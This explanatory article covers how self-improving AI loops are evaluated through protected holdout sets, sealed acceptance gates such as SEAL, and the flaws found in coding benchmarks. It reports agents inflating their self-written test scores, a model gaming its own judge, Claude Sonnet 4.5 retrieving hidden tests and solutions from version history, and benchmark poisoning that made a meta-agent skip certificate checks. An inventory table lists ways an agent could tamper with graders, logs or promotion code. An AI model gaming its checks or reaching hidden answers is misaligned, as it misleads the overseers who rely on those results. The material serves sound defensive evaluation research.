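# Protected holdout sets and sealed evaluation for AI systems that change themselves

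## How a self-improvement loop decides what to keep, and what makes its evidence informative

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system, or a program working on it, repeatedly proposes a change to the system, tests the changed version, and keeps or discards it. The loop keeps whatever scores well, but a changed version can score well without being any better at its job. Developers use protected holdout sets and sealed evaluations to guard against this. A holdout set is a collection of tasks that developers keep out of development. A *sealed evaluation* is stricter because the changing system cannot read or alter the tasks, the grading or the detailed results.

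### One turn of the loop

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fixes bugs in software projects, follows standing instructions in a text file, and keeps submitting patches it has never run. The loop begins when the agent finds this habit in the records of its work. It drafts a new instruction to run the tests before submitting, then attempts a set of coding tasks with that instruction in place. These tasks played no part in the drafting. If the results are good enough, the instruction stays in the file and governs every later task. If they aren't, the agent goes back to the old file, and in both cases the model's weights stay the same.

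A change counts as self-improvement only if it persists. Pu and colleagues consider a reminder to run the tests a temporary adjustment if it applies to one submission and is gone by the next. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, based on whether a change alters how the agent solves later tasks.

The *incumbent* is the version in use, here the agent with its current instructions. A *candidate* is a proposed changed version. The *proposer* generates candidates. In this example it is the agent itself, but it can also be a second model, a search program or a person. *Promotion* is the decision to replace the incumbent with a candidate, and the *acceptance rule* is the stated condition for promotion, such as "the candidate solves at least ten more of the 100 test tasks". A *grader* scores each output. For a bug fix, the grader is often a program that runs the project's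 tests, but it can also be a proof checker, another model or a human reviewer. The *update boundary* separates what the loop can alter from what it can't. In the example, only the instruction file is inside the boundary. The weights, test tasks, grader and acceptance rule are outside it and stay fixed whatever the agent writes.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by what the loop changes: instructions, stored memories, reusable skills, program code or the model's weights. Instructions are about the mildest of these to edit, and a method called GEPA revises them after reading records of earlier runs. In another method, the model writes its own training material and developers fine-tune it on the result. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own source code, partly by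 comparing its attempt at a task with that of an agent from a separate line of descent. All these methods generate a candidate, get feedback on it, and then keep or discard it.

Such loops multiplied in 2026. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched a preprint archive for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants in titles and abstracts. They found 173 records up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them from 1 September or later. Some of that growth may be relabeling, since the search missed similar work under other names.

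The laboratories' own accounts are consistent with this. In September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In November METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine internal data, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (Diario Popular) gives a wide plausible range, 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, a share METR also called highly uncertain. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's staff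 still use the models mainly as assistants. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement in the models, the same problem the coding agent had on a smaller scale.

### Three sets of tasks

The owner of the coding agent wants it to do well on the bugs it will meet next month, and no finite test contains those. *True performance* is the expected score over the whole distribution of tasks that matter. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write it as

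$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim Q}[s(A, W)]$$

where $A$ is a system, $W$ is a task drawn from the distribution $Q$, and $s(A,W)$ is the score, between 0 and 1. Candidate $B$ improves on incumbent $A$ by $V(B) - V(A)$. If that difference is zero or negative and the loop promotes $B$ anyway, the result is a *false promotion*. A tie counts as false. It may do little harm, but it is no progress, and the loop will log it as progress.

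Nobody observes $V$ directly. In a *formally checked evaluation*, a machine verifies a proof or checks every case of a finite model, so no sampling is needed. Most bug reports don't specify correct behavior precisely enough for that, so a loop usually has to infer improvement from a sample of tasks. How informative that sample is depends largely on what else it has been used for.

*Development data* are tasks and scores that the proposer may see and use freely. The coding agent should study its failures on them, since that is how it learns that it submits untested patches. The *acceptance set* consists of protected tasks used only to decide promotions. The *reporting set* is also protected, but it is used only to report the final result and influences no decisions.

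The final figure needs its own locked-away set of tasks because the surviving candidate's score on the acceptance set is biased upward, even if nobody cheated. The candidate survived because it did well on that set, and some of that will have been luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that the gains that loops reported were larger than their gains on held-out items. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for a concealed reporting audit, which tests frozen candidates on independent outcomes and feeds no results back into the updates being assessed. In the experiments of *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), a separate scorer graded the saved version from every iteration on held-out data after the run had ended.

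Sun and colleagues' own experiment keeps all three roles apart. Their loop tuned a program that classifies forest land. The proposer had 50,000 examples for fitting candidates and 20,000 more for feedback. Promotions depended on an acceptance set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the researchers estimated true improvement on another 50,000 that the loop never used. Their method gave the proposer *decision-only feedback* from the acceptance set, which means it revealed whether a candidate was promoted but no scores.

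Practice in the field is looser. Of the 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found that 54 (60%) report results on tasks that were not used to select anything. Another 14 used their evaluation tasks to select something, such as which saved version to report, and 9 had no evaluation beyond the development tasks. The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did much of the work of classifying the papers, and the share was 45% in a random sample where people checked the classifications.

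### When a pass counts as evidence

Passing a test is evidence of improvement only if better candidates pass more often than candidates that are no better. A test that every candidate passes doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one that passes candidates at random, however hard its tasks look.

Suppose the coding agent drafts 1,000 new versions of its instructions, and 10% of them are real improvements. The test passes 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the rest, so 80 of the 100 real improvements are promoted, along with 45 of the other 900 versions. Of the 125 promoted versions, 80, or 64%, are real improvements.

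Now let the loop influence the test, so that 60% of the rest pass. The 80 good promotions have 540 false ones for company, and the real share falls to 13%. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of candidates are real improvements, and the test passes a fraction $p$ of those and $q$ of the others,

$$\text{share of promotions that are real} = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi) q}$$

| Real improvements among candidates | Pass rate, real improvements | Pass rate, the rest | Promotions per 1,000 candidates | Share of promotions that are real |
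|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 125 | 64% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 620 | 13% |
| 10% | 100% | 60% | 640 | 16% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 800 | 10% |
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 65 | 25% |

How informative the test is depends on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, which is 16 in the sound test and 1.33 in the compromised one. When the two pass rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and real improvements make up 10% of promotions, the same share as among the untested drafts, so the test does no better than random selection. Even if every good candidate passed the compromised test, the share would rise only to 16%.

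The promotions column shows that the compromised loop promotes about five times as many candidates as the sound one, so anyone who judges the two by their logs will think the worse loop is more productive.

The last row of the table assumes the same sound test and no interference, but the agent has already found the easy improvements and only 2% of its new drafts are good. Most promotions are then false. An acceptance rule that worked well early on can therefore become too lax as good drafts become rarer.

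Sampling error can make a self-improvement loop keep changes that don't help and reject ones that do, even when the test is uncompromised. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same 100 tasks and their results differ on 20. If the two are equally good, the candidate has an even chance of winning each of those 20, so a rule that promotes whichever scores higher would promote it 41% of the time. If one candidate in ten were better than the incumbent and the rest only equal to it, about one promotion in five would be a real improvement, even if every better candidate passed. To promote fewer than 5% of the equal candidates, the rule has to require at least 15 wins out of 20, a lead of ten tasks. A candidate that truly wins four in five of the disagreements meets that requirement 80% of the time, but one with a slight, real advantage usually fails.

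### How a test loses its independence

The move from 5% to 60% can happen only if the test depends on the loop in some way. Chen and colleagues say an independent audit needs tasks that played no part in selection and a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the judge inside the loop. A system that can edit the test defeats both requirements at once, so it makes sense to start with that case.

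**The system writes or alters the test.** If the coding agent maintains its project's test files as well as its instructions, it can delete a test that keeps failing or add thirty easy ones, and the next candidate's score goes up whatever its merits. Tidying up a flaky test can have the same effect, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let seven models write both game-playing programs and the tests for them. All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-assigned score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. In 14 of Chen and colleagues' 90 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to constrain the changes.

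**The system shares the grader's errors.** Here the test is safely outside the update boundary, but the grader's judgment is flawed. If the coding agent wrongly treats a function as returning dates in American order, and the model that reviews its patches makes the same mistake, the wrong patch passes. Over many rounds, the loop will select for such mistakes because they pass review. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20. Fresh tasks marked by the same judge would not have exposed the problem. A different judge might not have either, because judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

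**The system adapts to results over many rounds.** *Adaptive reuse* means testing later candidates on data whose earlier results helped to shape them. The coding agent keeps each rewording of its instructions that raises its score slightly, builds the next rewording on it, and tests the result on the same 100 tasks. After enough rounds, the instructions suit those 100 tasks in ways that don't help the agent fix next month's bugs. This can happen even if the tasks stay secret and the grader is perfectly accurate.

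*PACE* (2026) compares keeping every change that raises a reused development score to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whichever reach significance. In its experiments, small language models rewrote their own prompts this way, and between 30% and 100% of the changes they kept were false improvements. The rate evidently varies a good deal with the setting. Sun and colleagues used a different task and at least 2,000 examples in the acceptance set, and found that up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the evaluation schemes of current systems.

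Some false promotions would occur even without adaptation. Chen and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about noise, a loop whose proposals never help will still accept some of them and report a gain, and that this gain grows with the number of candidates scored. Sun and colleagues list adaptive dependence separately from two simpler sources of error: picking the luckiest of several candidates within a round, and running many rounds of tests. Both would arise even with new tasks every time, and standard statistical corrections account for them using the number of tests. Those corrections assume that each candidate is independent of the data used to judge it, which is no longer true after the first round of reuse.

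## What must lie outside the system's reach

Working backward from the promotion decision to everything that could alter it is a safer way to draw the update boundary than listing what the loop is meant to change, such as one instruction file. An agent that can run commands and edit files can usually change far more than it is meant to.

### Taking the inventory

For the coding agent, a short script makes the decision by checking the difference between the candidate's score and the incumbent's against a threshold. Each score comes from a grader, which reads the output of a program running on some machine. A sampler draws the tasks from a pool. The owner lists all of these and asks whether the candidate or the proposer can write to, read, or otherwise influence each one.

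Write access lets the loop change the result directly, and read access lets it fit a candidate to the tasks it will be tested on. Influence over which tasks are chosen is harder to spot. Suppose the owner fills the holdout pool with bugs that the agent has already fixed, because those have known answers. The agent can't open the pool, but its past work determines what goes in, so the pool will lack the kinds of bug the agent never manages to fix.

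The candidate and the proposer need separate entries in the inventory because the candidate has its tools while the test is running, whereas the proposer usually sees logs and scores afterwards. If a human engineer drafts the candidates, she belongs in the inventory too, because reading failed acceptance tasks would help her much as it would help a model.

Outsiders who can add tasks to a loop's benchmark may also be able to change the agent's instructions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which a "meta-agent" rewrites the agent that does the work. They poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions of the agent inherited that instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks, even after further rounds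 on a clean benchmark.

For the coding agent, the finished inventory might look like this:

| What the decision depends on | How the loop could reach it | Where the owner puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and expected answers | The agent edits the test files or finds the answers in the project's history | A store that neither the candidate nor the proposer can open |
| Task sampling | The proposer chooses the tasks, or redraws until it gets an easy set | A sampler that the owner controls and runs once per candidate |
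| Grader | The candidate changes the grading code or leaves a note for the reviewing model | A separate process that receives only the finished output |
| Threshold and number of attempts | The proposer lowers the threshold, or resubmits one candidate until it passes | A rule that the owner writes down in advance, with a counter for attempts |
| Incumbent's score | The agent slows the incumbent down so that it runs out of time | A fresh run of both versions under the same limits |
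| Test machine | One candidate leaves files behind that help the next | A clean machine for every run |
| Promotion code | The candidate installs itself as the current version | An account whose credentials the agent doesn't hold |
| Logs | The agent deletes the record of failed attempts | A store that accepts new entries but no edits |

The owner then moves everything in the left-hand column out of the system's reach. The candidate's outputs still have to cross the boundary to be graded, and the decision has to come back. Permissions have to enforce the rest of the separation. A line in the instruction file that forbids editing the tests can't enforce it, because the loop can edit that line.

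Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes that a separate administrative identity hold the protected parts, which run on a separate machine for high-risk systems. These parts include an evaluator with hidden tasks, the success criteria, the audit log, limits on computing and spending, and the means to restore an earlier version or shut the agent down. The agent can request permission but can't edit any of them. If the evaluator's result is uncertain or the log is incomplete, the system refuses the change.

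Yang reports no implementation, so the design is untested. It may also have a gap, because Yang includes "evaluator allocation" among the components that the agent may revise at the highest level of self-improvement. If that covers the choice of evaluator for each candidate, the agent could send its weak candidates to a lenient one without touching anything on the protected list.

### Matching the audit to the change

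An inventory goes out of date when the loop starts editing something new. Wang and colleagues' survey *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) deals with this by ordering self-evolution in five levels, from an agent's outputs (L0) to its evaluation criteria (L4). Tencent Hunyuan's post announcing the survey, *New Research on Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), gives the core principle as "no update should control the only evidence used to accept itself". An agent may therefore keep its own tests as long as other evidence also counts.

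Chen and colleagues describe the survey's *matched-audit principle* as calling for evidence that suits the component that changed and comes from tasks not used in selection. Pu and colleagues add that the survey pairs each update boundary with promotion criteria, recovery controls and outside evidence, so an owner who widens the boundary has to revise all three.

Chen and colleagues describe four kinds of change, drawing partly on the survey, and the coding agent can illustrate each. If the agent corrects a single patch, the correction affects only that patch, and the project's tests may be enough, provided the agent can't edit them. A new line in the instruction file affects all later work, so the audit needs a sample of later tasks that nobody used in drafting the line.

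The agent might also rewrite the procedure it uses to draft instructions. A high score for the current version doesn't show that the new procedure is better, because the old one might have produced an equally good version. Chen and colleagues call for a *swap test*, in which researchers apply the old and new procedures to the same starting agent with the same budget, then audit the resulting versions. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 started both procedures from identical systems with the same budget.

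Finally, the agent might change what counts as success, for example by accepting any patch that a reviewing model approves. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, so the audit needs a standard that the loop can't revise. Some systems change their evaluators on purpose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents and evaluators together.

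An audit at the wrong level can pass every change and still miss the failure. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their own tests, but the robot never completed the task those skills were for.

### The limit on evidence the system controls

Suppose the owner skips all this and relies on what the agent can see and produce, such as its own tests, their results and its notes. Guo and colleagues state a limit that applies to any acceptance rule built on such evidence. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of the evidence when a candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and $P_-$ its distribution when the candidate is worse. The *total variation distance* between them, $\mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad candidates produce evidence that looks exactly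 alike, and 1 if their evidence never overlaps. If the rule rejects a fraction $\alpha$ of the good candidates and accepts a fraction $\beta$ of the bad ones, then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

Any fixed rule accepts when the evidence falls in some set $E$. Evidence from a good candidate falls in $E$ with probability $P_+(E) = 1 - \alpha$, and evidence from a bad one with probability $P_-(E) = \beta$. The difference, $1 - \alpha - \beta$, can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference over all events. Rearranging gives the bound.

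If 80% of good candidates and 60% of bad ones get a perfect score on the agent's own tests, and the agent has no other useful evidence, the distance is 0.2. A rule that accepts only perfect scores then rejects 20% of the good candidates and accepts 60% of the bad ones. These error rates add up to 0.8, the minimum the bound allows. The compromised test in the earlier coding agent example had the same pass rates, and only 13% of promotions there were real improvements.

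Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other. An owner who rejects at most 5% of good candidates must accept at least 75% of bad ones, and at any threshold at least one of the two error rates is 40% or higher. Asking the agent to think harder about its results doesn't help either, because a report computed from the same evidence can't separate good from bad any better than that evidence does.

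The bound applies to the sum of the errors, so it still allows a rule that never promotes a bad candidate. If a fifth of good candidates showed some sign that no bad candidate showed, a rule that accepted only those would make no false acceptances, but it would reject the other four-fifths. Such a sign is hard to find when an agent writes its own tests, since it can write tests that almost anything passes.

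Guo and colleagues note that the limit is severe only when the distance is small, so their result doesn't establish that self-written tests are always uninformative. Outside evidence isn't always useful either. The owner learns nothing from a secret test that good and bad candidates pass equally often.

### A sealed acceptance loop

Guo and colleagues built an acceptance loop that adds outside evidence and lets the agent keep its own tests. They call it the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL, where "exogenous" means that the evidence comes from outside the agent. The thing under improvement is a program, which they call a policy, together with the tests the agent has written for it. One round works as follows:

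1. The agent submits a changed policy and a changed set of tests. If the submission fails basic validity checks, SEAL rejects it at once.
2. The agent's new tests score the new policy. SEAL logs this self-score but doesn't use it in the decision.
3. A hidden audit runs the incumbent and the candidate, with several repeats per test instance, and averages the results. Call the incumbent's average $b$ and the candidate's $c$.
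4. SEAL computes an allowance for small losses, $\delta = \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho\,|b|)$, and accepts the candidate if $c \ge b - \delta$.
5. If SEAL accepts, the new policy and tests both become current. If it rejects, the old policy and the old tests both stay. The agent learns which of the two happened and nothing else.

The design rests on four conditions. The operator fixes the audit's test instances and rules of play, so the agent can't choose easy ones. The agent can't see the instances, rules or scores, so it can't fit a policy to them. It gets only one bit of feedback, so it has no audit score to optimize. Finally, a version that clearly does worse never becomes the starting point of the next round, so the audit protects the owner from a decline as well as measuring it.

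The main experiment used five Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. In each run, a language model started with a weak game-playing program and an initial set of tests, and edited both over ten rounds. The researchers then estimated the final program's true skill by running it on 30 full games with random seeds that the model never saw. These games also changed the conditions, for instance by making the console sometimes repeat the previous move. The results never affected acceptance, so these games were a reporting set, while SEAL's audit was the acceptance set.

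The 15 programs that played worse than random despite high self-scores came from runs without any gate. Six of them were Pong programs that scored −21.0, the lowest possible result but only slightly below the random-play average of −20.7. Their self-scores of 0.83 to 1.00 were still badly wrong. Of the other nine, four came from a single model, Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.5, a strong model, also failed in this way. It gave its Seaquest program a perfect self-score, but the program scored zero, where random play gets 68.4.

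Guo and colleagues also tried to repair the self-written tests without outside evidence. One repair allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and another required the candidate to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, both did worse than no protection for four of the six models compared. An agent can make its tests stricter on situations that rarely come up in play, and beating a trivial baseline doesn't show that a candidate is as good as the program it would replace.

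The average Breakout score rose with SEAL for all six models. Gemini-3-Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. But each average covers only three runs, which vary widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro improved from 19.1 to 35.1, but its best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart. Gemini-3-Flash is the only model whose published spreads guarantee that its worst run with SEAL beat its best run without it.

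Results were similar in three of the other games. Across 12 pairings of model and game, SEAL raised the final score in nine, tied in two and lowered it slightly in one. Both ties were Pong runs stuck at −21, where the agent had made no gains to protect.

### What the seal adds to keeping the incumbent

SEAL does two things at once. It measures candidates on hidden games, and it lets the agent return to its old version after a bad change. To separate these, the researchers ran a second gate that also restored the old policy and tests after a rejection but based its decision on the agent's own tests. They gave every condition the same number of proposals on Breakout:

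| Model | No gate | Gate on self-written tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average drop from best score to final | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The gate on self-written tests produced about four-fifths of SEAL's improvement over no gate, and for one model it did slightly better than SEAL. The best scores reached during the runs were similar in all three conditions, but the ungated agents overwrote the good programs they found. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the current program when a candidate looked worse.

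This fits poorly with the strongest reading of the study, that an agent's own tests can't protect it. Those tests evidently carried some information here, which the total variation bound allows. The main Breakout comparison favors the sealed audit more, with SEAL at least doubling the self-test gate's score for four of the five models that finished under both conditions. But that comparison didn't equalize the number of proposals, so extra search may explain some of the difference. The comparison that did equalize them was a pilot on a single game. Together, the two comparisons leave the size of the seal's own contribution quite uncertain.

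The evidence for secrecy is a little better. In one condition, the agent got the same audit but also saw the audit's scores after a rejection. SEAL, which hides those scores, had a higher average for five of the six models and tied on the sixth. If disclosure made no difference, all five would favor secrecy by chance about one time in 32. The largest gap was for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which fell from 35.1 to 12.7 with disclosure, but its runs also varied the most. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 30.0 with SEAL and 28.0 with disclosure, which is far too close to separate with three runs.

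SEAL's acceptance rule blocks clear losses but doesn't require a gain, so it will promote candidates that only match the incumbent or are slightly worse. Those that only match it count as false promotions. Each promoted candidate becomes the standard for the next comparison, so the losses can add up. If the rule allowed a 5% loss per promotion, ten promotions in a row at that limit would leave $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the original score. An owner can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version accepted so far, which limits the total measured loss to the amount allowed for one promotion.

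A candidate with a better audit score can still be worse in use. In one longer DeepSeek-V4-Flash run on Breakout, SEAL accepted a second version because its audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, while its estimated true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the program's estimated true score stayed at 13.8 for the rest of the run. Requiring a statistically reliable lead would have made the swap less likely. Keeping earlier versions, as Yang proposes, would at least let the owner go back once fresh tasks exposed the error.

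### Loops with and without a held-out gate

The Atari experiments concern small programs that play games. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) studies language agents that keep written advice for themselves, and compares several methods on the same models. The model's weights stay fixed, and the loop changes only the text in the prompt.

Their own method, RSEA, keeps a general strategy, a list of skills and step-by-step procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts development tasks, rewrites all three parts based on the results, and is tested on separate validation tasks. A rewrite that scores at least as well as the current text becomes the basis for further rewriting. The loop also stores the best text found so far and replaces it only when a rewrite scores strictly higher. The stored text starts out empty, so the method returns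 the plain agent if no rewrite beats it on the validation tasks. The search can still move to rewrites that only match the current score, but storing the best text avoids the drift that SEAL's allowance permits, at least on the validation tasks.

Dynamic Cheatsheet, one of the methods without a held-out gate, rewrites a single page of notes as it works. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it solved 70.7%, compared with 69.3% for RSEA and 64.6% for the plain agent. On WebShop, a simulated online store where scores range from 0 to 1, it scored only 0.136, while the plain agent scored 0.429. Every rewrite RSEA tried hurt performance on the WebShop validation tasks, so its gate rejected them all, and RSEA scored 0.437.

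The WebShop result supports using a gate, but the methods it compares differ in more than their gates. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts procedures from successful runs, has no held-out gate either. It had the best WebShop score of any method, 0.460, and solved 51.7% of the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, compared with 40.0% for RSEA and 41.7% for the plain agent. So a loop without a gate can still outperform other methods if its changes happen to be good.

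In a fairer test, Nguyen and colleagues also removed only the gate from RSEA. On ALFWorld, the version without a gate scored 100% on the tasks it used for selection and 66.7% on the final test. The version with the gate scored 67.3% on the final test, 0.6 percentage points higher, and the plain agent scored 63.6%. Anyone who read only the ungated version's selection score would badly overestimate it, but the 33-point drop doesn't mean that the agent had become worse, because both scores come from the same agent.

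They call the gated loop "monotone-safe", meaning it never does worse than the agent it started from, but that guarantee covers only the validation tasks. On the final tests, RSEA solved one task fewer than the plain agent on τ-bench and one fewer on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with one random split per benchmark and only 60 and 30 test tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

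Strict gates can reject real improvements, and a normal log doesn't show this because nobody goes back to test the rejected versions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports an experiment that did test them, using DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. The researchers used 48 validation tasks per setting to decide which candidates to adopt, then ran every valid candidate, adopted or not, on 56 other tasks that had not been used in generation or validation. Only two candidates had passed validation. Both met the improvement target on the new tasks, but so did a substantial fraction of the rejected ones. Some of those were probably lucky, since 56 tasks is also a small sample. Still, a rule strict enough to avoid false promotions on 48 tasks will also reject many real improvements.

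## Assembling the protected tasks and deciding how many are needed

A larger acceptance set lets the owner of a loop insist on reliable gains while rejecting fewer real ones. The extra tasks help only if they resemble the work the system will do, the system hasn't seen their answers, and those answers are correct. In 2026, two of the best-known AI benchmarks turned out to contain far more flawed tasks than earlier estimates suggested.

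### From a target to two locked sets

The owner starts by writing down which tasks the system is meant to handle. For the coding agent, these might be all the bugs that users report in the company's own projects next month, in the proportions in which they report them. A public benchmark of bugs from a dozen open-source projects covers a different set of bugs, so a gain on it may not carry over to the company's projects.

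The next step is to collect tasks and discard any that the system may have trained on. Training here includes the loop's own history, so if the agent saved notes on a bug last week, or developers fine-tuned its model on the fix, that bug belongs with the development data.

The owner then divides the remaining tasks at random between the acceptance set and the reporting set, before the loop produces its first candidate. Related tasks have to stay in the same set. For example, one code change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separately reported bugs. If one of those bugs went into the development data and another into the acceptance set, the agent could pass the protected task with a fix it had already studied.

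Once the sets are final, the owner records a *cryptographic hash* of each, which is a short string calculated from the files that changes if any character in them changes. The owner recomputes the hashes before every test. If they match the recorded ones, nobody has swapped or edited a task since the split, though someone may have read one. If the hashes are public and the answers are short, an outsider could use the hashes to confirm guesses, so it is safer to add a long random string to each file before computing the hashes.

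A lock is most useful when the plan goes wrong. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write tests for programming problems, and used hashes to tie together their task sets, splits and analyses. Their plan for one protected group required at least 40 tasks from each of two sources, with 20 known-faulty programs per task. Only 36 tasks from one source qualified, so the researchers stopped before running any model. They lowered the requirement to 18 faulty programs, which left them with 138 tasks, and recorded the change before they had any results. They describe the group as amended rather than pristine. Without the record of this change, a reader couldn't distinguish it from one made to rescue a disappointing result.

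Someone also has to check the answers, preferably before the lock. An expert can solve each task without looking at the answer key, and the owner can run a few correct but differently written solutions through the grader. If an error turns up later, the owner corrects it, records the new hash beside the old one and reruns the incumbent, because its old score no longer applies.

### Where fresh tasks come from

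Writing new tasks in private is the most direct protection against *contamination*, which means that test tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, an approach OpenAI calls resource-intensive. The tasks also reflect what the experts think the job involves, which may differ from what users ask for.

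Tasks dated after the training cutoff are easier to collect, since users file new bug reports every day. A model can't have trained on a fix that a developer wrote after its training data ended. But a cutoff date applies to only one model, and a candidate may use a newer model or weights that the loop has trained on recent code. The agent can also look up the fix during the test. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recovered hidden tests and reference solutions from later entries in a project's version history. The research organization Epoch AI deletes that later history and cuts off network access when it runs one coding benchmark, as it explains in *SWE-bench Verified*.

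Generating variants of existing tasks takes even less work. The owner changes a task's names, numbers or inputs, or asks a model to write a new one. A model that remembers the original may be able to solve a close variant, and the answer supplied with a more distant one may be wrong. Liang and colleagues checked answers written by two small models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, against three accepted programs, using only inputs on which all three programs agreed. On 114 locked tasks, one model's answers matched in 28% of cases and the other's in 50%, though stronger models may well do better.

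Taking the answers from a single accepted program didn't solve the problem. With that program as the answer key, tests put through a round of mutation appeared to catch 11.6 to 12.6 percentage points more faulty programs than the original tests on the locked tasks. When Liang and colleagues removed every test on which the other accepted programs disagreed, about 2 points of that gain remained. Two reviewers examined a sample of the disputed inputs and jointly judged about 94% of them invalid because they broke the problem's rules. The answer-key program still returned outputs for these inputs, and the scoring treated those outputs as correct.

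Tasks from real use come closest to the target, but their correct answers may not be known for weeks, and they may contain private data. They also reflect what people already trust the system to do, so the owner has to deliberately add the kinds of bug that users have learned not to give it. Outsiders can also plant tasks among them.

### Two benchmarks that failed an audit

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that a fix has to pass. Three software developers reviewed every task before the benchmark's release, and Epoch AI once put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%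 of them, or about 82 tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models tend to fail. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 16% of the benchmark is flawed, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix fails if it calls the function anything else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the bug report didn't specify. One of these tasks came from the SymPy change, and its description covers only one of the three bugs that its tests check.

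OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced original fixes or exact task wording for at least some tasks. The published examples show that the models had memorized material from the benchmark, but not how much.

Contamination makes the flawed tests more harmful. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the bug report leaves out, so it passes a test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details from the project's release notes. A loop that trains on public code could get new versions promoted on such a set just by memorizing more of it.

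OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. By July, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, and the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from version histories.

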